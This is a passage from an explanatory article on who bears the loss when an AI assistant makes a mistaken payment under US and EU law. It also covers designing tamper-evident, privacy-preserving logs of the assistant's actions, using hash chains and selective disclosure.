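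For now, who bears the loss when an assistant makes a mistaken payment depends largely on payment laws that predate assistants, and how courts will apply them is partly a guess. In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorised bank transfers, often to $50 if she reports a stolen card or password quickly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether the assistant counts as such a person, whose payment she authorised, or only as a tool she used to pay, the bank probably doesn't have to refund her if it overpaid by mistake.

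A user may have to keep what her assistant buys. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Her remaining option would be a claim against the provider, perhaps for breach of contract or negligence, but she would have to show what went wrong inside a system she can't inspect.

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and she usually bears no more than €50 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. For many online payments, the bank must also tie her approval to a specific amount and payee, much as a cart mandate does. If she approved the full sum on her phone, the payment was authorised even if the assistant misunderstood her. If the assistant used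 a stored login and she approved nothing, she has a stronger claim to a refund, but the bank may argue that sharing the login was grossly negligent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Jenkins and colleagues also discuss, treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A user could therefore have a claim if her assistant deleted her photographs, but not if it overpaid a plumber. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw.

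The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but an assistant that pays household bills is unlikely to qualify as high-risk.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The user will need records to prove who is responsible. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered logs to ease the conflict between traceability and privacy. They don't specify a design, but one for the plumber's payment could have three layers. The first would hold the payee, amount, time and mandate, for the bank. The second would list the tools the assistant called, the emails it opened and the version of the model, for an investigator. The third would hold the encrypted text of the emails, to be opened only if the other two couldn't settle a dispute.

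A provider accused of causing the loss may also be the one keeping the log. To make tampering detectable, the harness can give each entry e<sub>i</sub> a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where H is a function that gives a different result if anyone changes its input. If the harness sends the latest fingerprint to the bank with each payment, the provider can't later rewrite an earlier entry without creating a mismatch. The chain can't reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start.

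Selective disclosure lets the user prove one detail of a record without revealing the rest. The harness stores a separate fingerprint for each detail v<sub>j</sub>,

$$c_j = H(r_j, v_j)$$

and signs the whole list. To prove the amount, she reveals only the amount and its random number r<sub>j</sub>, and the bank recalculates the fingerprint. Without the random number, the bank could discover details she hadn't revealed by trying every possibility. There are only 100,000 amounts up to £1,000, which a computer could test almost instantly.

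Jenkins and colleagues also want retention rules that separate routine data from evidence. EU payment law offers a starting point, since it gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A provider could keep the first layer for that long and delete the email text much sooner, unless the user disputes the payment. However, the email text would be gone if the user noticed the mistake late.

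Choosing what to reveal is harder when other people's information is involved. Suppose an assistant looking for an invoice opened an old estimate and an email from the user's sister about her divorce. An investigator needs to know that the assistant read the estimate, but doesn't need the sister's email. Somebody has to look through the emails to decide which ones matter. The provider would be choosing the evidence in a dispute about its own conduct, while the user may not recognise the email that misled her assistant.
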